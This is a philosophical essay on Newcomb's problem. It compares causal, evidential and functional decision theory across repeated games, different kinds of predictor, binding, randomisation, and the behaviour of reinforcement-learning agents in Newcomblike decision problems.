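Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why one-boxing and two-boxing both seem right to many people. The argument starts from Lewis's claim that Newcomb's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation. Schmidt-Petri takes game theory to recommend defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in one that repeats an indefinite number of times. An agent should therefore take both boxes in a single game and only box B in the repeated one. Nozick's description leaves it unclear which game he meant, so one-boxers and two-boxers may each be giving the right answer to a different problem.

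The same approach is supposed to explain the predictor's success. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly. On this view, a forecast that matches the choice is unsurprising and doesn't require a supernatural predictor. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005), the published version of the argument, cites earlier work on repeated versions of both puzzles, the philosopher Roy Sorensen's 1985 article "The Iterated Versions of Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma".

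Schmidt-Petri's explanation of the predictor's success treats the predictor as a player with its own payoffs, which Lewis's equivalence does not do. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) said that the forecasting could be automatic, with a computer sending a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. Such a machine has no aims. Lewis also described the prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, so a single Newcomb problem supplies only one player's half of the game. *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, which defends Lewis's thesis against Bermúdez and Sobel, likewise obtains a strategic game only by combining two such problems.

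Even if the predictor has preferences, they would have to be unusual for Newcomb's problem to be a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. For the predictor, this means leaving box B empty for an agent who then one-boxes, which is a wrong forecast. A predictor that cares about being right would not rank that outcome first. *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel, 1991) argues that only some versions qualify. In those versions, both the agent and the predictor prefer correctly forecast one-boxing to correctly forecast two-boxing. A predictor that cares only about accuracy is indifferent between the two.

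Schmidt-Petri's advice for the repeated game can hold without these aims. It requires a forecast that responds to the agent's earlier choices, and a simple mechanism can provide one. Suppose that a machine fills box B in every round until the agent first two-boxes, then never fills it again. If the chance of another round is always *q*, one-boxing throughout has an expected total of $1,000,000/(1 − *q*). Taking both boxes now and in every later round has an expected total of $1,001,000 + $1,000*q*/(1 − *q*). One-boxing is better when *q* exceeds 0.001, the same threshold as against the last-choice predictor.

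Indefinite repetition does not by itself give the agent a reason to one-box, however. If the predictor leaves box B empty in every round no matter what she does, she should always two-box, and the predictor will always be right. Similarly, permanent defection by both players remains an equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

The explanation of the predictor's accuracy is weaker. In a single game, two rational players both defect, so this predictor leaves box B empty for everyone and is right about everyone who two-boxes. This is the lazy predictor again, and even EDT recommends two-boxing against it. The account explains the high rate of correct forecasts, but its forecasts don't depend on the agent's choice, and that dependence is what made the rate a reason to one-box. The diagnosis of an ambiguity also seems incomplete,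 since Lewis favored two-boxing and Yudkowsky and Soares favor one-boxing, though all three understand the game to be played once.

### What the agent can find out by playing

An agent who one-boxes in every round and always finds the million learns very little about how the predictor works. She would see the same result if it simulated her, went by her last choice or her overall record, relied on her nationality (if people from her country usually one-box), or filled the box for everybody.

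She can learn more by two-boxing once after a long run of one-boxing, and then going back to one box:

| Predictor | Box B when she two-boxes | Box B in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulating** | Empty | Full |
| **Record-based, uses the last choice** | Full | Empty |
| **Record-based, counts the majority** | Full | Full |
| **Trait-based, forecasts one-boxing** | Full | Full |

The player has to keep two-boxing to distinguish the majority counter from the trait-based predictor. After 20 one-boxings, the majority counter fills the box for her next 20 two-boxings. One-boxings then make up exactly half of her record, which is no longer a majority, so the box is empty the next time. A trait-based predictor that goes by nationality keeps filling it.

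How she decides to deviate affects what she can learn about the predictor. If she tosses a coin, a simulator that can reproduce her thinking but not the coin toss may leave the box full, and she will mistake it for a predictor that ignores her reasoning. If she deviates every tenth round, a record-based predictor may notice the pattern and leave the box empty in those rounds, as a simulator would. The best test is a deviation that she reaches by reasoning and that can't be predicted from her earlier choices. Even then, a single unexpected result might be the predictor's error, so she needs several tests if the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

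If the box is empty in the round when she deviates, something about that particular choice is connected to the contents. The predictor might be simulating her, but could also be reading her intentions from her face, or cheating by emptying the box after seeing her choose.

These tests are also expensive. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she faces a perfect simulator or a trait-based predictor that always fills her box. Two-boxing once costs her $999,000 if the predictor is the simulator and gains her $1,000 if it is not, an expected loss of $499,000. If the box is full, she can two-box in every later round and gain an extra $1,000 each time. The chance of that is one half, so the test is worth an expected $500 per later round and pays for itself only if more than 998 rounds remain. In a short series, an agent who wants money should usually one-box without testing.

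### Can Carl learn that he is predictable?

The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT also claims that a follower of CDT can never learn that a predictor is reliable about him, although he can easily learn that it is reliable about other people. Suppose a predictor runs its forecasting program before Carl, who follows CDT, makes his choice. It runs the program again afterwards, then looks at what he did. Both forecasts always match his choice. Supposedly, Carl cannot represent or learn of this agreement, however often he sees it.

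This is false as a claim about Carl's beliefs. Suppose he has two-boxed 100 times against a simulator and found box B empty 99 times. CDT allows him to learn from experience, so he should think the next forecast is about 99% likely to be right, and he can bet on it with an onlooker before the round starts. He can also expect the second run of the program to agree with the first.

The claim is right about how Carl values his acts. His choice does not change the probability *p* that the box is full. If he supposes that he one-boxes, the forecast is right with probability *p*, and if he supposes that he two-boxes, it is right with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever he has learned, but the expected-value argument for one-boxing needs a sum above 1.001. Carl can therefore become nearly certain that the predictor will be right about him without gaining any reason to one-box.

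This assumes that he already knows the causal graph. Suppose instead that he has to learn it from experience and varies his choices. The opaque box is full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both. If he treats his choices as experiments, he will conclude that they control the contents, and he will one-box on what he thinks are causal grounds. Leslie (1991) uses the term "quasi-causing" for a similar relation between a person and his exact double in the other half of the universe. Someone who wants a bird killed there need only throw a stone here. Leslie denies that this is true causation but thinks it guarantees results just as well. A learner who sees only choices and contents would get the same data whether the relation was causation or quasi-causation.

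An advocate of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision discussed below, has claimed for this reason that almost any sensible learning program will end up one-boxing if the game repeats. However, a mathematical result seems to show the opposite.

### Programs that learn to take both boxes

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each act and comes to favour the acts that have brought the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such programs do when rewards depend both on the act performed and on the program's policy, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible acts. The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Careful driving may be best on any single day, but if other drivers learn that a type of car is always careful, they start cutting in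 front of it.

The standard model in this field, a Markov decision process, consists of states, acts, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. Bell and colleagues let the rewards and the probabilities of moving also depend on the policy, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. In their version of Newcomb's problem there is only one state. Box A holds 5 and box B holds 10 or nothing. If the program one-boxes with probability *p*, box B is full with probability *p*, whichever act the program then happens to perform. One-boxing has an average reward of 10*p*, two-boxing has an average reward of 10*p* + 5, and the policy as a whole earns

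*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time. But the programs that Bell and colleagues study estimate the average reward of each act and shift towards the act with the higher estimate. In every row, the average reward is 5 higher for two-boxing. A program that one-boxes 90% of the time will therefore start to two-box more often, so box B will be empty more often. Both averages then fall, but the difference between them stays at 5, and the program's reward moves towards 5, although one-boxing every time would give it 10.

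Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that a program's estimates become accurate in the long run and that it eventually chooses the act with the highest estimate almost always. If its policy converges, it converges to one that is *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every act the policy ever selects is among the best available given that policy. Always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy in their Newcomb problem. Philosophers had already debated whether rational decisions must be ratifiable, and this result shows that ratifiability also limits which policies such a program can converge to.

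A program that eventually stops experimenting only has to meet the weaker condition that all the acts it still performs pay equally well. Always one-boxing meets this condition trivially, because it involves only one act. Such a program might settle on one-boxing and earn 10 every time, provided it never tries two-boxing again and records the payoff of 15.

The conflict with the claim that learners one-box arises because Bell and colleagues' predictor knows the program's probabilities but not which act they will produce on a given occasion. When the program two-boxes by chance, the opaque box usually contains what it would have contained if the program had one-boxed. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor instead forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. With a perfect forecast, one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing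 always yields 5, so the same program learns to one-box. They consider their version more realistic for artificial agents, which can choose at least pseudo-randomly while someone with access to their source code knows the probabilities.

A program can make the same mistake against the last-choice predictor, where the link is purely causal. If it chooses independently in each round and one-boxes with probability *p*, it also one-boxed last time with probability *p*, so box B is full with probability *p* whatever it chooses now. A program that credits each choice only with the reward from the same round will therefore learn to two-box. To learn the better plan, it has to keep track of its last choice and treat the next round's reward as partly due to this round's choice.

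### When learning never settles

In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, always one-boxing is the best policy but fails the condition for stable learning. In other problems the best policy is stable, but some programs cannot reach it. Their example is Death in Damascus, in which a person must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he predicts she will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability one half. But a common type of program chooses the act with the highest estimated value, except in a small and shrinking share of trials when it chooses at random. It never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so its policy never settles.

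Another common type, called softmax, makes an act gradually more likely as its estimate rises, and favours the highest estimates more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If *q* is the probability of going to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 10*q* on average and Aleppo 10 − 5*q*, which are equal when *q* = 2/3. Going to Aleppo with that probability is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In thousands of simulated runs, softmax programs reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

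Several policies can also be stable at once. In one coordination game, the program meets an opponent that draws its act from the same policy. Both get 2 if they choose *a*, 1 if they choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all strongly ratifiable, so a program can settle on *b* and get 1 instead of 2.

Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy plays each act with equal probability. Learning pushes a softmax program away from that policy, so the program's policy almost surely never settles. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, simulated programs cycled through the acts more and more slowly. Bell and colleagues believe even the share of rounds in which such a program plays each act may never settle,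 but they could not prove this.

### An agent that compares whole policies

Bell and colleagues' programs go wrong in Newcomb's problem because they choose policies but assign values to acts. A program that assigned values to policies would compare 10 for always one-boxing with 5 for always two-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares policies in this way. Infra-Bayesianism separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty that it has no grounds to express that way. The agent calculates each policy's expected reward under every hypothesis that it can neither rule out nor assign a probability to, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

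In their Newcomb experiment, box A holds $1 and box B holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes, and a predictor of accuracy 0.5 forecasts it half the time regardless of her policy. The agent's expected reward in dollars is 10 times the probability of a one-boxing forecast, plus 1 − *p*, because she also gets the $1 in box A whenever she two-boxes. Raising *p* changes the expected reward at a rate of 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The best policy above 0.55 is always to one-box, for an average of $10α, and below 0.55 it is always to two-box, for an average of $11 − $10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average.

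On average over 1,000 episodes, the simulated agent chose the best policy both above and below the threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policies in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the coordination game.

The agent in the Newcomb experiment starts with the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the agent can learn to one-box. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The 1,000 episodes confirm that the program carries out the calculation correctly. The worst-case rule, the distinctive part of infra-Bayesianism, also seems to make no difference here, because an agent that knows exactly how the predictor works has only one hypothesis to consider.

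Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", and that EDT gives the same answer but misrepresents the causal structure. The experiment cannot support that comparison, because an EDT agent choosing among policies would calculate the same expected rewards and make the same choices at every level of accuracy. So would a CDT agent who could choose her policy before the predictor read it.

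To learn a policy's value by playing, an agent would have to follow it for many rounds and record her earnings. With the usual prizes and a perfect simulator, 100 rounds of one-boxing would earn $100,000,000 and 100 rounds of two-boxing would earn $100,000. The comparison would be clear, but it would cost her $99,900,000 in forgone winnings. The last-choice predictor would give her nearly the same totals, differing by at most $1,000,000 in the first round of each series. She would learn to one-box against both predictors, but not that she could safely take both boxes in the last round against the last-choice predictor.

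## What happens to the forecast when the agent changes strategy?

An agent who has one-boxed for years may take both boxes tomorrow. Whether the predictor foresees this depends on what kind of change it is, because "changing strategy" can mean at least four things:

- The agent keeps the same policy, but the policy responds to what has happened so far. For example, she always meant to take both boxes in game 101, and game 101 has arrived.
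- She adopts a new decision procedure. For example, a lifelong follower of CDT comes across an argument for FDT and follows FDT from then on.
- She binds herself, which means making sure now that she will one-box later, whatever she thinks about it by then.
- She randomises, leaving the choice to a coin or some other chance device.

Suppose a simulating predictor copies the agent on Monday, runs the copy on Tuesday, and fills box B or leaves it empty on Wednesday. The agent chooses on Friday. A record-based predictor follows the same timetable but looks only at the agent's earlier games.

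| Change | Simulating predictor | Record-based predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Same policy, different choice** | Foresees it if the copy receives the same history | Misses it unless earlier games show the pattern |
| **New decision procedure** | Foresees it if she has it by Monday | Misses it until enough new choices are on record |
| **Binding** | Foresees it if she binds herself by Monday | Misses it unless it affects the games on record |
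| **Randomising** | Can work out the odds but not the outcome | Can estimate the odds from past outcomes |

A simulation can predict an agent's change of mind, even if it happens after Monday, when the causes of the change were already present in what the predictor copied. If the agent changes her mind on Thursday because of a thought that would have occurred to her anyway, an accurate copy has the same thought on Tuesday. But if she changes her mind because a stranger hands her a book, the copy never meets the stranger, and the forecast describes what she would have done without the book.

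A forecast based on the agent's record changes much more slowly. Suppose the predictor counts all her past games and fills box B only if she has one-boxed more often than she has two-boxed. If she two-boxes 100 times and then switches to one-boxing, she finds box B empty in the next 101 games and gives up $101,000 in total. In game 202, she finds $1,000,000 in box B, almost ten times what she gave up, so switching is worthwhile if she expects to play that long. A more sophisticated predictor might also notice that she has switched strategies before and give less weight to her older choices.

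### Does the agent have to wait and see?

The two proponents of FDT who disagreed about the 101 games later discussed agents who change strategy. The one who had defined subjunctive dependence in terms of source code conceded having probably criticised MacAskill's reading of the old definition rather than what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, but still thought the new definition more useful. An agent who is free to change strategy and is trying to outwit the predictor should not regard the forecast and her choice as subjunctively dependent, and the new definition implies this. Under the old definition, it seemed less clear what she should think. It would be silly for her to call them dependent "so far", or to wait until she had finished playing to decide whether they had been dependent all along.

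The other proponent replied that the two definitions agree here. If the agent's code changes before game 101, different code produced the record, so the forecast does not fully depend on the code she now runs. If the code stays the same but takes the history of play as an input, its output can differ from game to game, so again the forecast is not fully dependent under either definition. This reply is right if the question is whether the forecast depends on her output for game 101, and only that dependence matters to her choice.

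The worry about hindsight confuses what makes the forecast depend on the agent's present reasoning with how anyone could find out that it does. The procedure she followed in the first 100 games and the one she brings to game 101 are facts about her before she chooses, so the dependence doesn't require anything to happen afterwards. Hindsight isn't a reliable test of it either. Suppose she lets a coin toss decide game 101 and ends up one-boxing, as she did in all the earlier games. Her choice matches the forecast, but the forecast did not depend on the coin toss.

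The agent does face a practical difficulty, because she cannot inspect her own decision function. She has to judge whether her reasons now are the ones she acted on in the earlier games. They probably are if she is going through the same reasoning for the 101st time, but probably not if she has just thought of a way to outwit the predictor. She rarely has to be sure, though, because the usual threshold of one in a thousand applies here too.

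### Choosing an output or choosing a program

The source-code definition comes from a broader view, on which decision theory is about which source code an agent should run rather than which choice she should make. On this view, FDT is what CDT recommends to someone choosing a program before the predictor examines it. Carl, who follows CDT, makes no mistake in taking both boxes, although he was mistaken to be running CDT.

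Yudkowsky rejected this account in a comment on it. An agent who follows FDT, he wrote, does not choose her algorithm, which is fixed, but she determines its output by running it. In his example, a predictor makes an agent a surprise offer of $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would now raise her hand. Someone else offers her $1,000 to keep it still. Fiona, who follows FDT, raises her hand. She does not change anything that happened a minute ago, but in Yudkowsky's view she controls what the earlier state implied, because it implied her own reasoning. Carl keeps his hand still and takes the $1,000, although he would have accepted a new decision procedure if someone had offered it to him more than a minute earlier.

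The two views differ when a predictor rewards the program instead of the choice. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that rewards only agents whose program picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punishes those who reach the same choice by other reasoning. Someone choosing a program to meet this predictor should take the alphabetical one. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be the useful program to have, but still called it irrational. If decision theory were only about which program to run, it would be hard to distinguish a useful program from a rational one, because the best program would depend entirely on which predictors the agent was going to meet.

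An agent who selects her source code must use some source code to select it, which seems to start a regress. Letting her select it also removes the disagreement that the theories were supposed to settle. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* describes a version in which each player submits a program, a human reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly, and the program then plays. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that one-boxes. In a further version, the program plays many games and receives an input before each choice. The code reader sets the amounts in some games, and chance sets them in the others. If the input shows which kind of game it is, both camps should submit a program that one-boxes when the code reader sets the amounts and takes both boxes when chance does.

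One-boxers and two-boxers agree about which program to submit, but disagree about what to do once the predictor has read the program and it is running. Yudkowsky's account addresses that question, but relies on counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents). The source-code view doesn't need them, but it includes no separate advice for an agent whose program is already running.

### Binding before the examination

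Suppose Carl learns on Sunday that a 99% accurate predictor will examine him on Monday. If he binds himself to one-box on Sunday evening, he causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and his expected payoff is $990,000. If he does not, he will take both boxes on Friday, the predictor will probably foresee this, and his expected payoff is $11,000. He should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind himself.

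If Carl first hears about the predictor on Thursday, box B is already full or empty. Binding himself to take only box B cannot change that, and would cost him the $1,000 in box A. On both Sunday and Thursday, he judges binding by its effects. It would have been worthwhile on Sunday because it could still have influenced what went into box B, but by Thursday it no longer can.

To commit credibly to one-boxing, Carl needs to make two-boxing either impossible or unprofitable. A promise is not enough, because on Friday he will gain $1,000 by breaking it, and a good predictor knows this. For example, he could sign an enforceable contract on Sunday to forfeit $2,000 if he takes both boxes. On Friday, one-boxing would then be worth $1,000 more to him than two-boxing, whatever box B contained, so he would one-box on purely causal grounds.

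Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses "binding" in a stronger sense, which he takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. An agent who binds herself in this sense carries out the plan on Friday like an automaton, without weighing the options or making a decision. Schwarz can therefore say that a rational agent might end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box. He has some sympathy for the claim that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves this way, which would also help them make credible threats and promises.

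Binding can also be useful to followers of EDT if they will learn the forecast before they act. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so neither CDT nor EDT recommends it. If she follows either theory and knows what she would do on arrival, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. She would therefore bind herself in the desert if she could. Fiona, who follows FDT, pays without binding herself, because FDT tells her to act as she would have bound herself to act.

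### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages and gives different advice for each. In the first stage, before the predictor has gained the information it will use, the agent can still influence what goes into box B, so she should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second stage she can no longer influence it, and two-boxing is the rational option.

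The boundary between the stages is Monday, when the predictor copies the agent. A commitment on Tuesday doesn't affect the contents of box B, even though the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty only on Wednesday. For a record-based predictor, the boundary is the end of the last game it counts, so an agent who bound herself to one-box in game 101 alone would not affect what is in the box.

For the second stage, Burgess has to explain why the agent should ignore the figures of 99% and 1%. He argues that they rely on hypothetical evidence, which she would have only if she performed the act in question. The evidence she actually has while deliberating gives the same probability of a full box for both acts, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. A follower of EDT will reply that considering an act means asking what one would learn by performing it, so the argument is unlikely to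 change anyone's mind. Every causal decision theorist can still accept the division into stages, which does not depend on this argument.

Nobody can profit from both pieces of advice with the same predictor. If the agent commits herself on Sunday and then takes both boxes on Friday, her commitment was not binding, and an accurate predictor would have discovered this on Monday. Some readers who wrote to Gardner said that if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box. Some also hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they "gave the predictor too little credit". If the forecast came before they had heard of the problem, the readers who planned to settle on one box would instead take both, as Burgess also recommends.

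### Committing before there is a predictor

An agent is still in the first stage if no predictor has examined her yet, so it may seem sensible for her to become a committed one-boxer now, in case one does. Schwarz attributes this proposal to Spohn and answers it with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, and the transparent box again holds $1,000. But a demon has investigated what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would two-box there and nothing if she would one-box.

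Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon does not care what the agent does in this game. A committed one-boxer gets $1,000 and a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Suppose the agent will face one of the two games, that both investigators are infallible, and that *w* is the probability that she will face the original. Being a one-boxer is then better by

999,000*w* − 1,000,000(1 − *w*) dollars,

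which is positive only when *w* is above about 0.50025. Schwarz sees no reason to think that the original game is more likely than the revenge.

A reader replied that people constantly judge one another's character to decide how far to trust each other, which resembles the original problem, and that vengeful demons are rare. The reader seems right about how often each case occurs. Schwarz answered that in the everyday cases people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so the pay-offs may no longer match Newcomb's. If they don't, these cases give little support to a policy of one-boxing for money.

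### What CDT would turn into

An agent that can rewrite its own program can bind itself for all future games at once. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes what a CDT program would write if it had to code a new agent that it expected to face Newcomb's problem. The new agent would follow a hybrid of CDT and FDT, usually called Son of CDT.

Suppose Carl can rewrite his own program at 7 a.m. One perfect simulator copied him at 6, another will copy him at 8, and he will play one game against each. The rewriting will influence the second forecast, so he makes his successor take one box in that game. He believes he can't influence the first forecast, so he makes his successor take both boxes in that game to collect the extra $1,000. But the first simulator had already predicted the rewriting and left its opaque box empty.

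| Program | Game with the 6 a.m. simulator | Game with the 8 a.m. simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT, never rewritten** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **CDT, rewritten at 7 a.m.** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **FDT from the start** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

One objection was that Carl would install FDT outright, because a successor that follows FDT wins more money even when the predictor made its forecast before 7 a.m. The table seems to support this, but Carl cannot use the comparison because he believes his choice of successor doesn't affect what the 6 a.m. simulator put in the box. The objector later acknowledged assuming that creating a successor would make the predictor revise its forecast.

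Yudkowsky argues that other agents could exploit the hybrid. Suppose Carl has to propose a division of $10 with an opponent who follows FDT, and neither gets anything if the opponent refuses. If Carl is sure the opponent will refuse any share below $9.99, he offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. According to Yudkowsky, Carl's successor will do the same, because Carl does not think his choice of successor can affect the opponent's policy. A critic replied that the opponent would need to know the successor's history, which the successor could try to hide. The exploitation also seems to work only if the opponent's policy depends on a forecast of what Carl would build. If the opponent instead chooses a policy after examining the finished successor, Carl has an ordinary causal reason to build one that refuses such demands.

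Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT because an agent following it would abandon it for future problems but keep using it in those already under way. They report that Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational. The agent doesn't contradict itself, since rewriting a program and opening a box are different acts with different effects. No theory can recommend itself in all circumstances, because a predictor might punish whoever follows it. Yudkowsky claims only that FDT recommends itself wherever the payoffs depend on the choices an agent is disposed to make. This narrower claim still distinguishes FDT from CDT, because in the table CDT recommends its own replacement even though both simulators respond only to choices.

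### Leaving the choice to chance

In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor leaves box B empty if it predicts that the agent will deliberately randomise, for example by choosing according to whether the next object they see is blue. If the predictor always foresees this, an agent who one-boxes with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars. An agent using a device that selects one-boxing 999 times in 1,000 therefore has an expected payoff of one dollar.

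Without this rule, randomising can pay. Suppose the predictor knows *q* but cannot foresee what the device will say, and fills box B if *q* is above one half. The agent's expected payoff in dollars is then

- 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − *q*) if *q* is above 0.5
- 1,000(1 − *q*) if *q* is 0.5 or less.

In the first case she is certain to get the million, and she also gets the $1,000 whenever the device tells her to take both boxes.

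| Probability *q* of one-boxing | Box B | Expected payoff | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| 0.9 | Full | $1,000,100 | 90% |
| 0.6 | Full | $1,000,400 | 60% |
| 0.51 | Full | $1,000,490 | 51% |
| 0.5 | Empty | $500 | 50% |
| 0 | Empty | $1,000 | 100% |

No value of *q* is best, because the payoff keeps rising as *q* falls towards one half, but at exactly one half the agent loses the million. Her average gain over always one-boxing is always less than $500, and it depends on the predictor measuring *q* very precisely. At *q* = 0.51, she gains $490 on average if the predictor measures *q* correctly. If there is more than about one chance in 2,000 that it will put *q* at or below one half, she does better to one-box every time. A predictor that filled box B with probability *q* would remove the advantage.

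The forecast depends on *q*, not on the device's output, so each theory's advice depends on when the agent applies it. Fiona makes "one-box with probability 0.51" the output of her decision function and then follows the device. Carl would like to do the same, but if the device outputs "one-box", he can gain $1,000 by ignoring it. His real probability of one-boxing is therefore zero, and the predictor leaves box B empty. To avoid this, he has to bind himself to follow the device before the predictor examines him. Eve, who follows EDT, has a similar problem. Her choice of *q* is evidence about the forecast, but once she knows *q*, her act is no further evidence about box B, so she too will ignore the device and take both boxes.

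How well the predictor can forecast a random choice also depends on the device the agent uses. If she tosses her coin before Monday and remembers the result, a simulator can forecast her choice like any other. If the agent is a computer program that gets its "random" numbers from an ordinary algorithm, an exact copy started from the same state will produce the same numbers and the same choice. The predictor is limited to knowing the odds only when it cannot copy the device, such as one that relies on radioactive decay.

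A record-based predictor observes only the choices that result from *q*, not *q* itself. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.6 in each of 100 counted games, she has about a 97% chance of one-boxing in a majority of them. With a probability of 0.51, which does well against a predictor that knows *q*, that chance is only about 54%.

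## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers show that one-boxing is rational?

Random devices add at most a few hundred dollars to an agent's expected payoff, but the choice between one box and two makes a difference of almost a million. One-boxers often treat this difference as the best argument for their side, asking why two-boxers stay poor if two-boxing is rational. Suppose that 1,000 people one-box, another 1,000 two-box, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

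| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| **Box B full** | 990 people with $1,000,000 | 10 people with $1,001,000 |
| **Box B empty** | 10 people with $0 | 990 people with $1,000 |
| **Average** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers are richer on average, but they compare people whose opaque boxes had the same contents. Whether that box was full or empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, that problems of this kind reward irrationality. Nearly all the one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while nearly all the two-boxers took $1,000 when their only alternative was nothing. Joyce gave a similar defence in 1999, which Yudkowsky and Soares summarise as the view that we should not think less of an agent for meeting a predictor who penalises rational dispositions.

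Statisticians call a reversal like the one in the table Simpson's paradox. A hospital that treats most of a region's serious cases may have a higher death rate than another hospital, even if it does better with both serious and mild cases. A patient should still choose it, because her choice doesn't affect how serious her illness is. Two-boxers think the agent's choice likewise doesn't affect the contents of box B. Followers of FDT reply that the contents depend on the agent's decision function, so she should not hold them fixed when she compares her options. Both sides expect the same averages, so we can't use them to decide who is right.

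Defenders of FDT also cannot argue from the greater average wealth of one-boxers alone. If the predictor checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing, one-boxers again end up richer on average, yet FDT recommends two-boxing. Its defenders have to claim that a two-boxer would have been richer if her decision function had produced a different output, and that claim already assumes subjunctive dependence.

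### Rewarding a choice or a way of choosing

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor can make a bad decision theory profitable, for instance by rewarding only agents who decide by alphabetical order. Such a predictor rewards agents for how they decide, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the choice it foresees. As they put it, "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." An agent can one-box because of EDT, FDT or a whim and still find the million.

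They add that a charge of irrationality needs independent support. The alphabetical rule gives bad advice almost everywhere else, and EDT gives bad advice about the smoking lesion, so a critic can say that the predictor happened to reward a poor theory. FDT recommends smoking, so the critic can object only to its advice to one-box, and whether that advice is bad is the point in dispute. This is a fair reply to the charge, though it doesn't show that the richer agent is the rational one.

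To compare theories more generally, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They had found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they cannot define fairness exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game and Carl, who follows CDT, may win it, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. It seems more reasonable to compare Fiona's result in this game with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem that is unfair to another.

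In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem is not neutral even where it is clear. The post draws on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. If "depends" means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best in fair problems. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. FDT does best only if "depends" is read in a way that favours FDT. This seems right, so fairness cannot settle the dispute. The distinction between rewarding choices and rewarding methods still holds, but followers of EDT can use it just as well.

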